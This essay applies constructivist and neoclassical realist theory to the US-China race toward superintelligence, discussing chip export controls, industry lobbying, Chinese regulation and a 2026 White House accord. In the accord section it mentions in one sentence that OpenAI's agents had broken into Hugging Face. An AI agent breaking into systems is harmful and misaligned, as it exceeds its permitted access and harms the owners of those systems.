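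By these definitions the United States and China are rivals, since neither officially denies the other's right to exist. But Americans who favour racing often describe the contest as one between enemies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the claim in Aschenbrenner's essay that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." Someone who sees China as a rival could agree with Aschenbrenner about how powerful superintelligence would be and still doubt that Beijing would use it to conquer or destroy the United States.

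### Uncertain intentions

Dale Copeland, an American realist who reviewed Wendt's book in 2000, objected that Wendt had not dealt with uncertainty. Leaders can deceive each other with friendly gestures. Hitler signed a non-aggression pact with Poland in 1934 and invaded it in 1939.

Alter can learn about ego's intentions only from gestures that a hostile actor would be less willing to make than a peaceful one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose alter starts by putting the chance that ego is hostile at 50 per cent. A peaceful actor would make a reassuring gesture nine times in ten, and a hostile one six times in ten. After five reassuring gestures, alter should lower that chance to about 12 per cent. But if a patient aggressor would reassure as often as a peaceful actor, the chance remains 50 per cent however many gestures alter sees.

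Copeland also pointed out that intentions change, and constructivism gives states more reason to worry about this. If interaction and domestic politics can turn an enemy into a friend, they can also do the reverse. If a friendly government has a 2 per cent chance each year of being replaced by a hostile one, the chance of this happening within twenty years is about one in three.

Mearsheimer had argued in 1994 that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, so they must prepare for the worst. Wendt answered in *Constructing International Politics* that he couldn't be certain of his safety when he walked to class either. He had already argued in his 1992 article that society would be impossible if people planned only for the worst case, and that they instead judge what is likely from how others behave.

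Each side in this debate leaves out part of the calculation, because a sensible decision depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a state gains 1 by trusting a peaceful rival. If it would lose 2 by trusting a hostile one, it should trust its rival as long as the chance of hostility is below a third. If it would lose 20, the chance must be below about 5 per cent.

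Wendt's answer to the realists is much stronger if no lead in AI would be decisive. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a government that misjudged China could recover from its mistake, and both sides would have time to test each other's intentions. But if the first state to build superintelligence could disarm all the others, the government could not recover, and even a small chance that China was hostile might justify racing, unless the government thought the race itself was more dangerous.

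### Why shared beliefs are hard to change

Even if beliefs help to create an AI race, governments may not be able to end it easily by changing their minds. Wendt warns that the social origins of power politics do "not guarantee they are malleable."

He gives two reasons. Once most states compete, each faces the competition as a fact, and a state that alone trusts the others may suffer for it. Leaders also become attached to a role. They have made promises to voters and allies based on it, and tend to resist information that contradicts it. An American president who has said for years that China is racing would find it awkward to announce that it isn't.

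In Wendt's account, it also matters how deeply states hold a belief. They may follow a culture's rules because others force them to, because it serves their interests, or because they think the rules are right. He expects a culture, whether hostile or friendly, to be hardest to change in the last case. He remarks that realists, who think ideas matter little, should expect cultural change to be easy, while constructivists should expect it to be hard.

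Wendt's main example of deliberate change is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that his country would cut its armed forces by half a million men, without waiting for the West to do the same. A government planning an attack would have been reluctant to do that, so the cut gave Western governments evidence of Soviet intentions that a speech about peace could not. The weak Soviet economy also gave him a reason to save money, but it doesn't fully explain the cuts, because earlier leaders had kept the army large through years of stagnation.

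### A race that talk could start

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge applied a similar argument to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it can encourage developers to neglect safety and make governments less willing to cooperate. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Foreign Affairs* the next year that any country had less to fear from falling behind than from countries rushing to deploy unsafe systems because they believed they were in a race.

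A race could grow out of such talk the way hostility grows between ego and alter. American officials believe China is racing, so they restrict its access to chips. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to hold China back, so they spend more on chips and AI. American officials then cite the spending as proof that they were right.

Some of this has happened. The United States introduced sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022, nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2024 China set up its largest state fund for chipmaking so far, worth 344 billion yuan. But China had announced in 2015 that it wanted to make far more of its own chips, so the controls probably sped up this policy more than they created it.

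Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further in a chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the narrative of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar passage, according to which a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

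If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, "fiction" is a fair word only for the claim that China is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate the world. China certainly competes with the United States in AI, and its companies want to build better models than their American rivals.

American leaders do talk about winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. The same paper quotes the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race. Officials in both parties have held this belief. Axios journalists, also quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, wrote that in private every conversation with President Biden's senior officials about AI came back to beating China.

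Some people who spread this belief gain from it, but that doesn't make it false. These statements provide evidence about American policy but almost none about Chinese aims. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that such narratives drive competition and justify projects like Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, although nobody knows whether or when AGI will be feasible. But companies also have commercial reasons to build data centres, so some of that money would probably have gone into AI without any talk of China.

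### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The case that China is not racing rests largely on what its government says it wants. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about using AI in industry, science and public services. Its targets are more than 70 per cent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Rendall and colleagues add that China has not adopted the secrecy and technology controls that the superpowers imposed during the nuclear arms race. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, and a government hoping for a decisive lead would have reason to forbid this.

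In September 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, Chinese regulators also told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would probably have wanted every chip it could get.

The case that China is racing starts with an official 2017 plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's aim is AGI. In September 2025 the head of Alibaba described superintelligence as the goal beyond AGI, and the next month NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China programme to invest a trillion yuan in AI, and a Reuters report that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling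 to the United States.

Most of this is evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, and much less of it concerns superintelligence. The trillion yuan is for the whole industry, including robots and factories. The travel advice suggests that officials want to protect secrets, but they may also have feared that the United States would arrest executives. The company leaders' statements are more relevant, but American company leaders have made similar ones without any government programme behind them.

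The evidence against a race has a weakness too. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a government that wanted to race but couldn't might also concentrate on applications. It might allow open models because they help its companies win users and weaken the American leaders. Even China's refusal of Nvidia's chips could be part of a long race, if officials wanted to force companies to buy Chinese ones. China's behavior when it has more chips will therefore be better evidence than its behavior now. If the state concentrates those chips in one or two training projects and stops developers from publishing their models, that will look much more like a race.

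Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, limit their judgment to how China talks and behaves "at any rate in public". The sources they cite on Chinese aims are mostly from 2025 and early 2026, so they might not reflect a recent change. The September agreement on a dialogue adds little evidence about those aims. Beijing left the word "superintelligence" out of its name for the talks, but it could have done so either because it has no interest in superintelligence or because it wants to hide that interest.

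Public evidence indicates that China's government wants to lead in AI and stop depending on foreign chips, and some Chinese companies say they want to build superintelligence. But there is no good public evidence that the state has organised a crash programme to build it first. A secret programme is possible, although it would need data centres that are hard to hide.

American behaviour doesn't fit a simple race either. As Rendall and colleagues point out, Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But China might still start to race if its leaders come to believe the United States is racing for dominance.

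### Telling a belief from a capability

Even if officials believe they are in a race, that belief may not be causing the pressure to race, because they may simply have noticed what their rival can do. The best evidence of whether beliefs cause the pressure comes from periods when beliefs changed but capabilities did not, or the reverse.

In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president partly on the claim that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed otherwise. An intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers for missiles that could reach the United States at only 10 to 25. The supposed Soviet lead had existed only in American estimates and speeches. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.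 The Soviet build-up had other causes too, including the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis, but Soviet planners now had real American missiles to match.

In the late 1980s, Western governments became much less afraid of the Soviet Union, even though it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. They had changed their minds about what its leaders intended, as Wendt would expect.

The same comparison is possible for AI. If belief causes most of the American pressure to race, the pressure should rise after alarming speeches even when Chinese models have not improved, and fall if inspectors or spies establish that China has no superintelligence project. If capability causes most of it, the pressure should change with the size of the American lead, whatever Chinese leaders say or plan. It should also be about as strong if a democratic ally had as many chips and researchers as China.

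The timing so far gives some support to the view that belief drives the race. The 2022 chip controls came before ChatGPT, and the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, two months before a DeepSeek model alarmed American investors. But officials may have been acting on a reasonable forecast, and Chinese developers did come within months of the leaders. Officials could also keep racing after good inspections, as the United States kept building missiles after 1961. By then the belief might be too entrenched for evidence to change, or contracts and budgets might depend on it.

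### The bomb as a threat to everyone

A race can also continue because governments do not come to share a belief that would restrain them. Rendall (2026), in *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, asks why states adopted nuclear weapons and never gave them up. Macrosecuritisation failure is the failure to treat something as a threat to all of humanity that calls for extraordinary measures. Rendall builds on the political scientist Nathan Sears's work.

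In his summary of the article, Rendall traces the failure of the early plans for international control partly to disagreement about how dangerous the bomb was. President Truman was only half persuaded that such control was needed, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built armies, alliances and plans around the weapons, which had become hard to remove. Students of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone is sure what harm it will do.

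Rendall's other explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but would make one far more destructive. A small yearly risk adds up over centuries but may seem low to a president who serves for eight years. Each generation gets most of the benefit of deterrence and leaves much of the danger to later ones. Rendall doubts that ordinary people reason so cynically. In surveys, many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war might well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seemed distant and they could do nothing about it.

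Beliefs probably explain Truman's choices better than Stalin's. In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so Stalin had a strong reason to want his own whatever he thought about the future of humanity. Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, relies less on beliefs about a common threat to explain why early control fails. He argues that when a technology is new, uncertainty and unequal capacities prevent states from reaching strong agreements about it. These obstacles shrink with time, but by then societies depend on the technology. Rendall and Rabitz disagree about why early control fails, but both expect later control to be difficult.

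Rendall thinks AI may follow the same course. He suspects that aligning superintelligence may be a long and messy process whose results don't last, though many people expect the danger to pass once researchers learn how to do it. He borrows the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, except the top one, which kills everyone, and nobody knows where the top is. The next rung can always look worthwhile to a company that cares little about the distant future.

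In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Atomic scientists gave similar warnings in 1945 and 1946, when only one country had the bomb and no business depended on it. AI already earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year, so a president persuaded by the researchers would have to overcome commercial interests that Truman did not face.

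## Neoclassical realism: how domestic politics alters the response to pressure

Whether a president could overcome the commercial interests behind AI depends on domestic politics, which Waltz left out of his 1979 theory. Other realists who have since included it agree with Waltz that a state's position among other states limits what it can do, but they argue that this position affects policy only through the officials who judge it and the resources those officials can command. *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (Rose, 1998) reviewed several books that take this approach and named it neoclassical realism.

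### From power to policy

According to Rose, neoclassical realists think anarchy is "murky", so officials can't easily tell whether security is scarce or plentiful and have to judge from partial evidence. Theories that look only at the system usually assume instead that officials see the distribution of power roughly as it is and adjust to it.

One of his examples comes from the political scientist Randall Schweller. In August 1939 Stalin made a pact with Hitler because he expected France and Britain to fight Germany until all three were exhausted. France fell the next summer, and Stalin soon faced a Germany with no other great power left to fight on the Continent. Schweller thinks Stalin misjudged the balance of power and would have done better to oppose Hitler and threaten him with a war on two fronts. Many others made the same mistake, since few people foresaw how quickly France would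 collapse. But nobody could explain the pact from the true distribution of power alone.

Officials also differ in how much of their country's wealth they can use. In the decades after the Civil War, the United States became perhaps the richest country in the world, yet it turned down most of its chances to gain influence abroad. Fareed Zakaria explains this by separating national power, the resources of the whole country, from state power, the part its government can extract and direct. Presidents tried to expand abroad, but they had a tiny civil service and could not get men or money from the states or the public. The federal government grew in the 1880s and 1890s, mainly to deal with the effects of industrialisation, and expansion abroad followed.

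A government that can't easily raise resources may use a foreign quarrel to do it. Thomas Christensen argues that Truman in 1947 and Mao in 1958 both wanted costly long-term programmes in response to shifts in the balance of power, and both expected the public to resist paying for them in peacetime. Each found hostility between the United States and Communist China useful for winning support, though neither wanted that hostility for its own sake. A president who wants more data centres and power stations could find a Chinese threat useful in the same way, and might then have trouble ending the quarrel that justified the spending.

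### When domestic politics matters most

Norrin Ripsman, Jeffrey Taliaferro and Steven Lobell tried to combine such studies into a single theory in *Neoclassical Realist Theory of International Politics* (2016). PRIO notes that they claim to explain everything from behaviour in a short crisis to long-term changes in the structure of the system.

Neoclassical realists ask how clear a state's situation is and how much room it leaves for choice. A situation is clear if officials can tell what the threats and opportunities are, how soon they will arrive and which response would be best. In late May 1940 British ministers could see that Germany was about to defeat France and might soon invade Britain. They still argued for three days over whether to explore peace terms, because the best response was much less clear than the danger.

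An environment is restrictive if a large threat or opportunity is close, and permissive if it is small or distant. Britain had very little room for error in 1940, while the United States had a great deal in the 1990s. Domestic politics should matter least when the signals are clear and the environment is restrictive. Otherwise, four domestic variables affect how the state responds.

| Variable | What it covers | When it should matter most |
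|---|---|---|
| Leaders' images | What the few people who make foreign policy believe about their rivals and the world | In a crisis, when a few people decide quickly |
| Strategic culture | Assumptions, widely shared in a country, about what threatens it and how it should respond | Over short and long periods |
| Relations of state and society | How far companies, voters and other groups support the government's aims and supply what it needs | Over months and years |
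| Domestic institutions | The rules about who may decide and who may block a decision | Over months and years |

### Responding too little and too much

Waltz expected states to balance against a strong and threatening neighbour. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), Schweller studied states that did not, and he calls this failure underbalancing. He argues that underbalancing is likely when leaders disagree about whether there is a threat or how to respond to it, when society is deeply divided, or when a government fears that the cost of arming will bring it down.

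France in the 1930s had all these problems. Many French conservatives feared communism at home more than they feared Hitler, and governments often lasted only a few months. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, which the peace treaty had closed to them, and France did nothing. French ministers were also waiting for Britain, as Waltz would expect when several powers face the same threat, so domestic division doesn't explain everything. Nor did division rule out a response, since six months later the left-wing government of Léon Blum began a large rearmament programme, although much of the country detested him.

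States can also respond too strongly. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder asked why great powers kept expanding after expansion had begun to make them less safe. He argued that narrow groups gain from empire or arms while everyone else shares the cost, and that these groups trade support with one another. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry and the navy wanted battleships, which alarmed Britain. Landowners wanted grain tariffs, which angered Russia. The army wanted a plan for a quick attack in the west. Together these policies gave Germany more enemies than any of the groups had wanted.

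Suppose each of three groups wants a programme that would gain it 6, but would make each of the other two groups lose 2 and the rest of the country lose 10. If the groups consider the programmes separately, two of the three will oppose each one. If they trade support and back all three, each group gains 6 and loses 4, for a net gain of 2, but the rest of the country loses 30.

To persuade the people who will pay, the groups claim that the country's safety depends on their programmes. Snyder calls these claims myths of empire. The German Navy League, which the steelmaker Krupp helped to finance, told the public that Germany's future required a great fleet. The groups usually knew more about their subject than the public did, and some came to believe their own claims. Snyder thought democracies were better protected against such myths than imperial Germany because voters who bear the costs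 can remove a government and critics can challenge its claims in public.

### Whether the theory could be wrong

A theory that can explain both Blum's rearmament and the inaction before it may be able to explain anything. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, complained that many recent realists kept only the assumptions of anarchy and rationality, which their opponents also accept. These realists relied mainly on beliefs, domestic politics and institutions to explain events, though earlier realists had tried to show that these causes were secondary. Legro and Moravcsik called this "minimal realism".

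Five scholars answered Legro and Moravcsik in an exchange of letters, *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?* (Feaver, Legro and colleagues 2000). One dispute was over how to measure power. William Wohlforth had studied American and Soviet estimates of each other's strength, and argued that these estimates captured real power better than the crude figures political scientists use. Legro and Moravcsik asked how anyone could know this without an accurate measure to compare the estimates with. They also accepted combining causes, and did so in their own research, but objected to calling the result a success for realism.

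Whether neoclassical realism rules anything out matters much more than its label to someone who wants to know how a government will respond to a rival's AI. Kevin Narizny pressed this point in 2017, and Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues debated it with him the next year. Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman wrote that states put security first, but that leaders in immediate danger of losing power may give up some security if they think the damage will be small. Narizny replied that a British government can fall at any time and an American president always has an election coming within two years. If nobody defines "immediate", and damage counts as small whenever the leader thinks it is, almost any choice fits the theory.

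The number of variables makes this worse. Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues (2020), in *Forum*, list regime type, public opinion, the media, culture, identity and several other variables that neoclassical realists have used, and accept that the list keeps growing. If each variable can either strengthen or weaken a state's response, four variables allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024. Only about a dozen states have been great powers in the last two centuries, so a scholar with ten variables could find a combination to fit each one.

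According to Messmer, who reviewed the 2016 book, it claims to have dealt with all the shortcomings that critics had found. The book answers part of the criticism by limiting the variables to four and specifying when each should matter. Linde Desmaele, a contributor to *Forum*, defends the approach differently, arguing that states copy successful rivals but add what they copy to existing institutions, which officials then defend for their own reasons. In her view, domestic politics can delay or reshape a state's response to pressure, but states that copy too little still fall behind.

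Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent doubt that domestic variables are needed. They found that between 1816 and 1990 great powers responded promptly to their rivals' military build-ups and innovations about 80 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that pressure from rivals matters. But if each response independently has an 80 per cent chance of being prompt, a state that faces ten such challenges has only an 11 per cent chance of answering them all promptly. Narizny added that the finding doesn't explain what states want. The finding also concerns whether states responded, and for AI much depends on how they respond. A government could answer a rival's new model by building a larger one, restricting chip exports, protecting its networks or proposing talks.

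An analyst can use the theory fairly by making a prediction before looking at the policy. An advance in AI usually sends unclear signals, because outsiders can't see unreleased models and nobody knows how soon a better model would bring a military advantage. The 2016 scheme therefore implies that leaders' images and strategic culture should matter a great deal, and that policy may change even when the rival's capabilities have not. If policy closely followed the gap between American and Chinese models, regardless of who held office or advised the president, the scheme would have failed.

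### Two governments and a rival's advance

President Trump sees AI mainly as a contest that the United States is winning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes an executive order that would have let developers submit advanced models for government review before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. Trump explained that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies for a voluntary review 30 days before release.

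If a lead over China is a reason to avoid rules, a Chinese lead would surely be a stronger one. It is therefore hard to think of any Chinese advance or failure that would make the president want rules. His reasoning depends much more on how he sees the contest than on who is ahead.

Xi Jinping seems to see AI differently. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China should rely on itself in AI and concentrate on applications, and warned of unprecedented risks. A leader with these views might respond to an American advance by spending more on Chinese chips and factory software. Xi's public statements can't show what he would do if he thought the United States was about to gain a decisive lead.

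Strategic culture inclines the United States and China to compete in different ways. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States founded a new military research agency and spent heavily on science education. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Americans who accept the comparison will tend to answer a Chinese model with a better American one. China remembers 1960, when the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and left the Chinese to finish their atomic bomb alone, which they tested four years later. American limits on chip sales resemble that withdrawal, and make self-reliance easier to defend even when foreign chips are better.

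Relations between state and society differ more. American companies own the country's leading models, so the government has to buy, persuade or pass laws to get what it wants from them. The companies also try to influence the government. Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman support a political fund called Leading the Future. Ferguson reports that it raised more than $125 million in a year and quotes its claim that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

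Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying with Snyder's cases, in which groups with special knowledge and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. They think some of the people involved believe what they say and others may be inflating the danger. They cite *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, which describes technology companies as power brokers in the "AI race".

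The comparison with imperial Germany is only partly right. AI companies know more than most legislators, and they would gain from lighter rules and faster permits while everyone shares the danger. But they don't all want the same thing. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Voters can also easily see some of the burdens of AI. Ferguson cites polls in which 76 per cent of Americans, and almost 80 per cent of Trump's voters, wanted more regulation. In 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion. As Snyder expected of democracies, the people who would bear those burdens have begun to object, although they have had more success against data centres than against AI models.

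The Chinese government can give its companies orders more easily, and it has used this power to restrain them as well as help them. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit certain chatbots and similar services to a security assessment and register them before offering them to the public. New rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the *South China Morning Post* (2026) reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the largest companies were withdrawing features.

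These rules are evidence against the claim that competition in AI prevents a state from regulating it. They are weaker evidence that China would slow the development of its most capable systems. Officials wrote them mainly to control political content, protect users and preserve public order, and a company can train a powerful model without offering it to the public. The American government could adopt strict safety rules without copying China's censorship.

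Institutions affect how fast each government can act. China's internet regulator can issue binding rules without a vote in parliament. In Washington, one party's senators can usually block a bill, so the easiest outcome is no law. The difficulty of passing federal laws also helps protect state AI laws from being overridden by Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In his March 2026 framework, he asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal AI regulator. By June, according to Ferguson, state legislatures had considered about 370 AI measures that year, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers.

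### Chips for China

A president can change export controls without Congress, so anyone who persuades him can get them changed quickly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made weaker to comply with earlier controls. In July the administration allowed them again. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

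The United States had the same president and the same rival throughout these eight months, and no change in the gap between American and Chinese models explains why policy moved in both directions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that the controls were driving China to build its own chips, and that America would lead if the world's developers relied on American hardware. Supporters of the controls answered that chips were what China lacked most. Both sides wanted the United States to win, so the pressure of the race can't by itself explain which policy Trump chose.

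Pressure from abroad still played a part. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. This gave Trump a reason to offer something in return. But a government convinced that the next few years of AI would decide its survival would hardly trade away advanced chips for minerals and a share of the revenue. The decision suggests that the administration treats AI as one interest among several.

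Permission to sell did not guarantee sales, because Beijing also had to let its companies buy. In August 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from Chinese data centres in its forecast for the next quarter, as HotHardware (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*.

### What a government could change at home

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Since May, when Trump postponed the voluntary reviews, China had done nothing to make such controls easier for American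 companies to adopt. Much had changed in the United States, however. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace.

The accord may do some good, since auditors and board members could notice dangers that managers prefer to ignore. But no one can punish a signatory that chooses a lenient auditor. Congress could require strict audits of every developer that sells in the United States, including foreign ones.

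States have begun to act before Congress does. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 813, introduced there the same year, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and that certified developers receive some protection against lawsuits, which could give companies a commercial reason to be careful. But developers might look for the most lenient certifier, and injured people might find it harder to sue, so the scheme's success would depend on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

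The usual objection to American rules is that they would help China. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of rule. Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind, which was Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag at the end of 2025, and that China keeps its present pace. A rule that adds three months of testing before every release, while developers continue their research, would cut the lead among released models to four months and leave it there. A rule that slowed American research by a quarter would shrink the lead by three months every year, and China would catch up in a little over two years. The second estimate probably overstates the loss, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Still, a government that wants to keep its lead has far more freedom to require testing than to slow research.

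A government could also rely less on companies for information about the race. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, has a budget of about $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a top laboratory pays a senior researcher. With more money and staff, it could test more Chinese models and give Congress an estimate of the gap with China from people who have no commercial interest in the answer. Better estimates might sometimes worry officials by showing that China was closer than they had thought.

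Beijing has similar choices. It could extend the tests it already requires for public chatbots to its most powerful models and let outsiders see the results. Neither government can use its own laws to limit what the other builds or to prove that the other is showing restraint.
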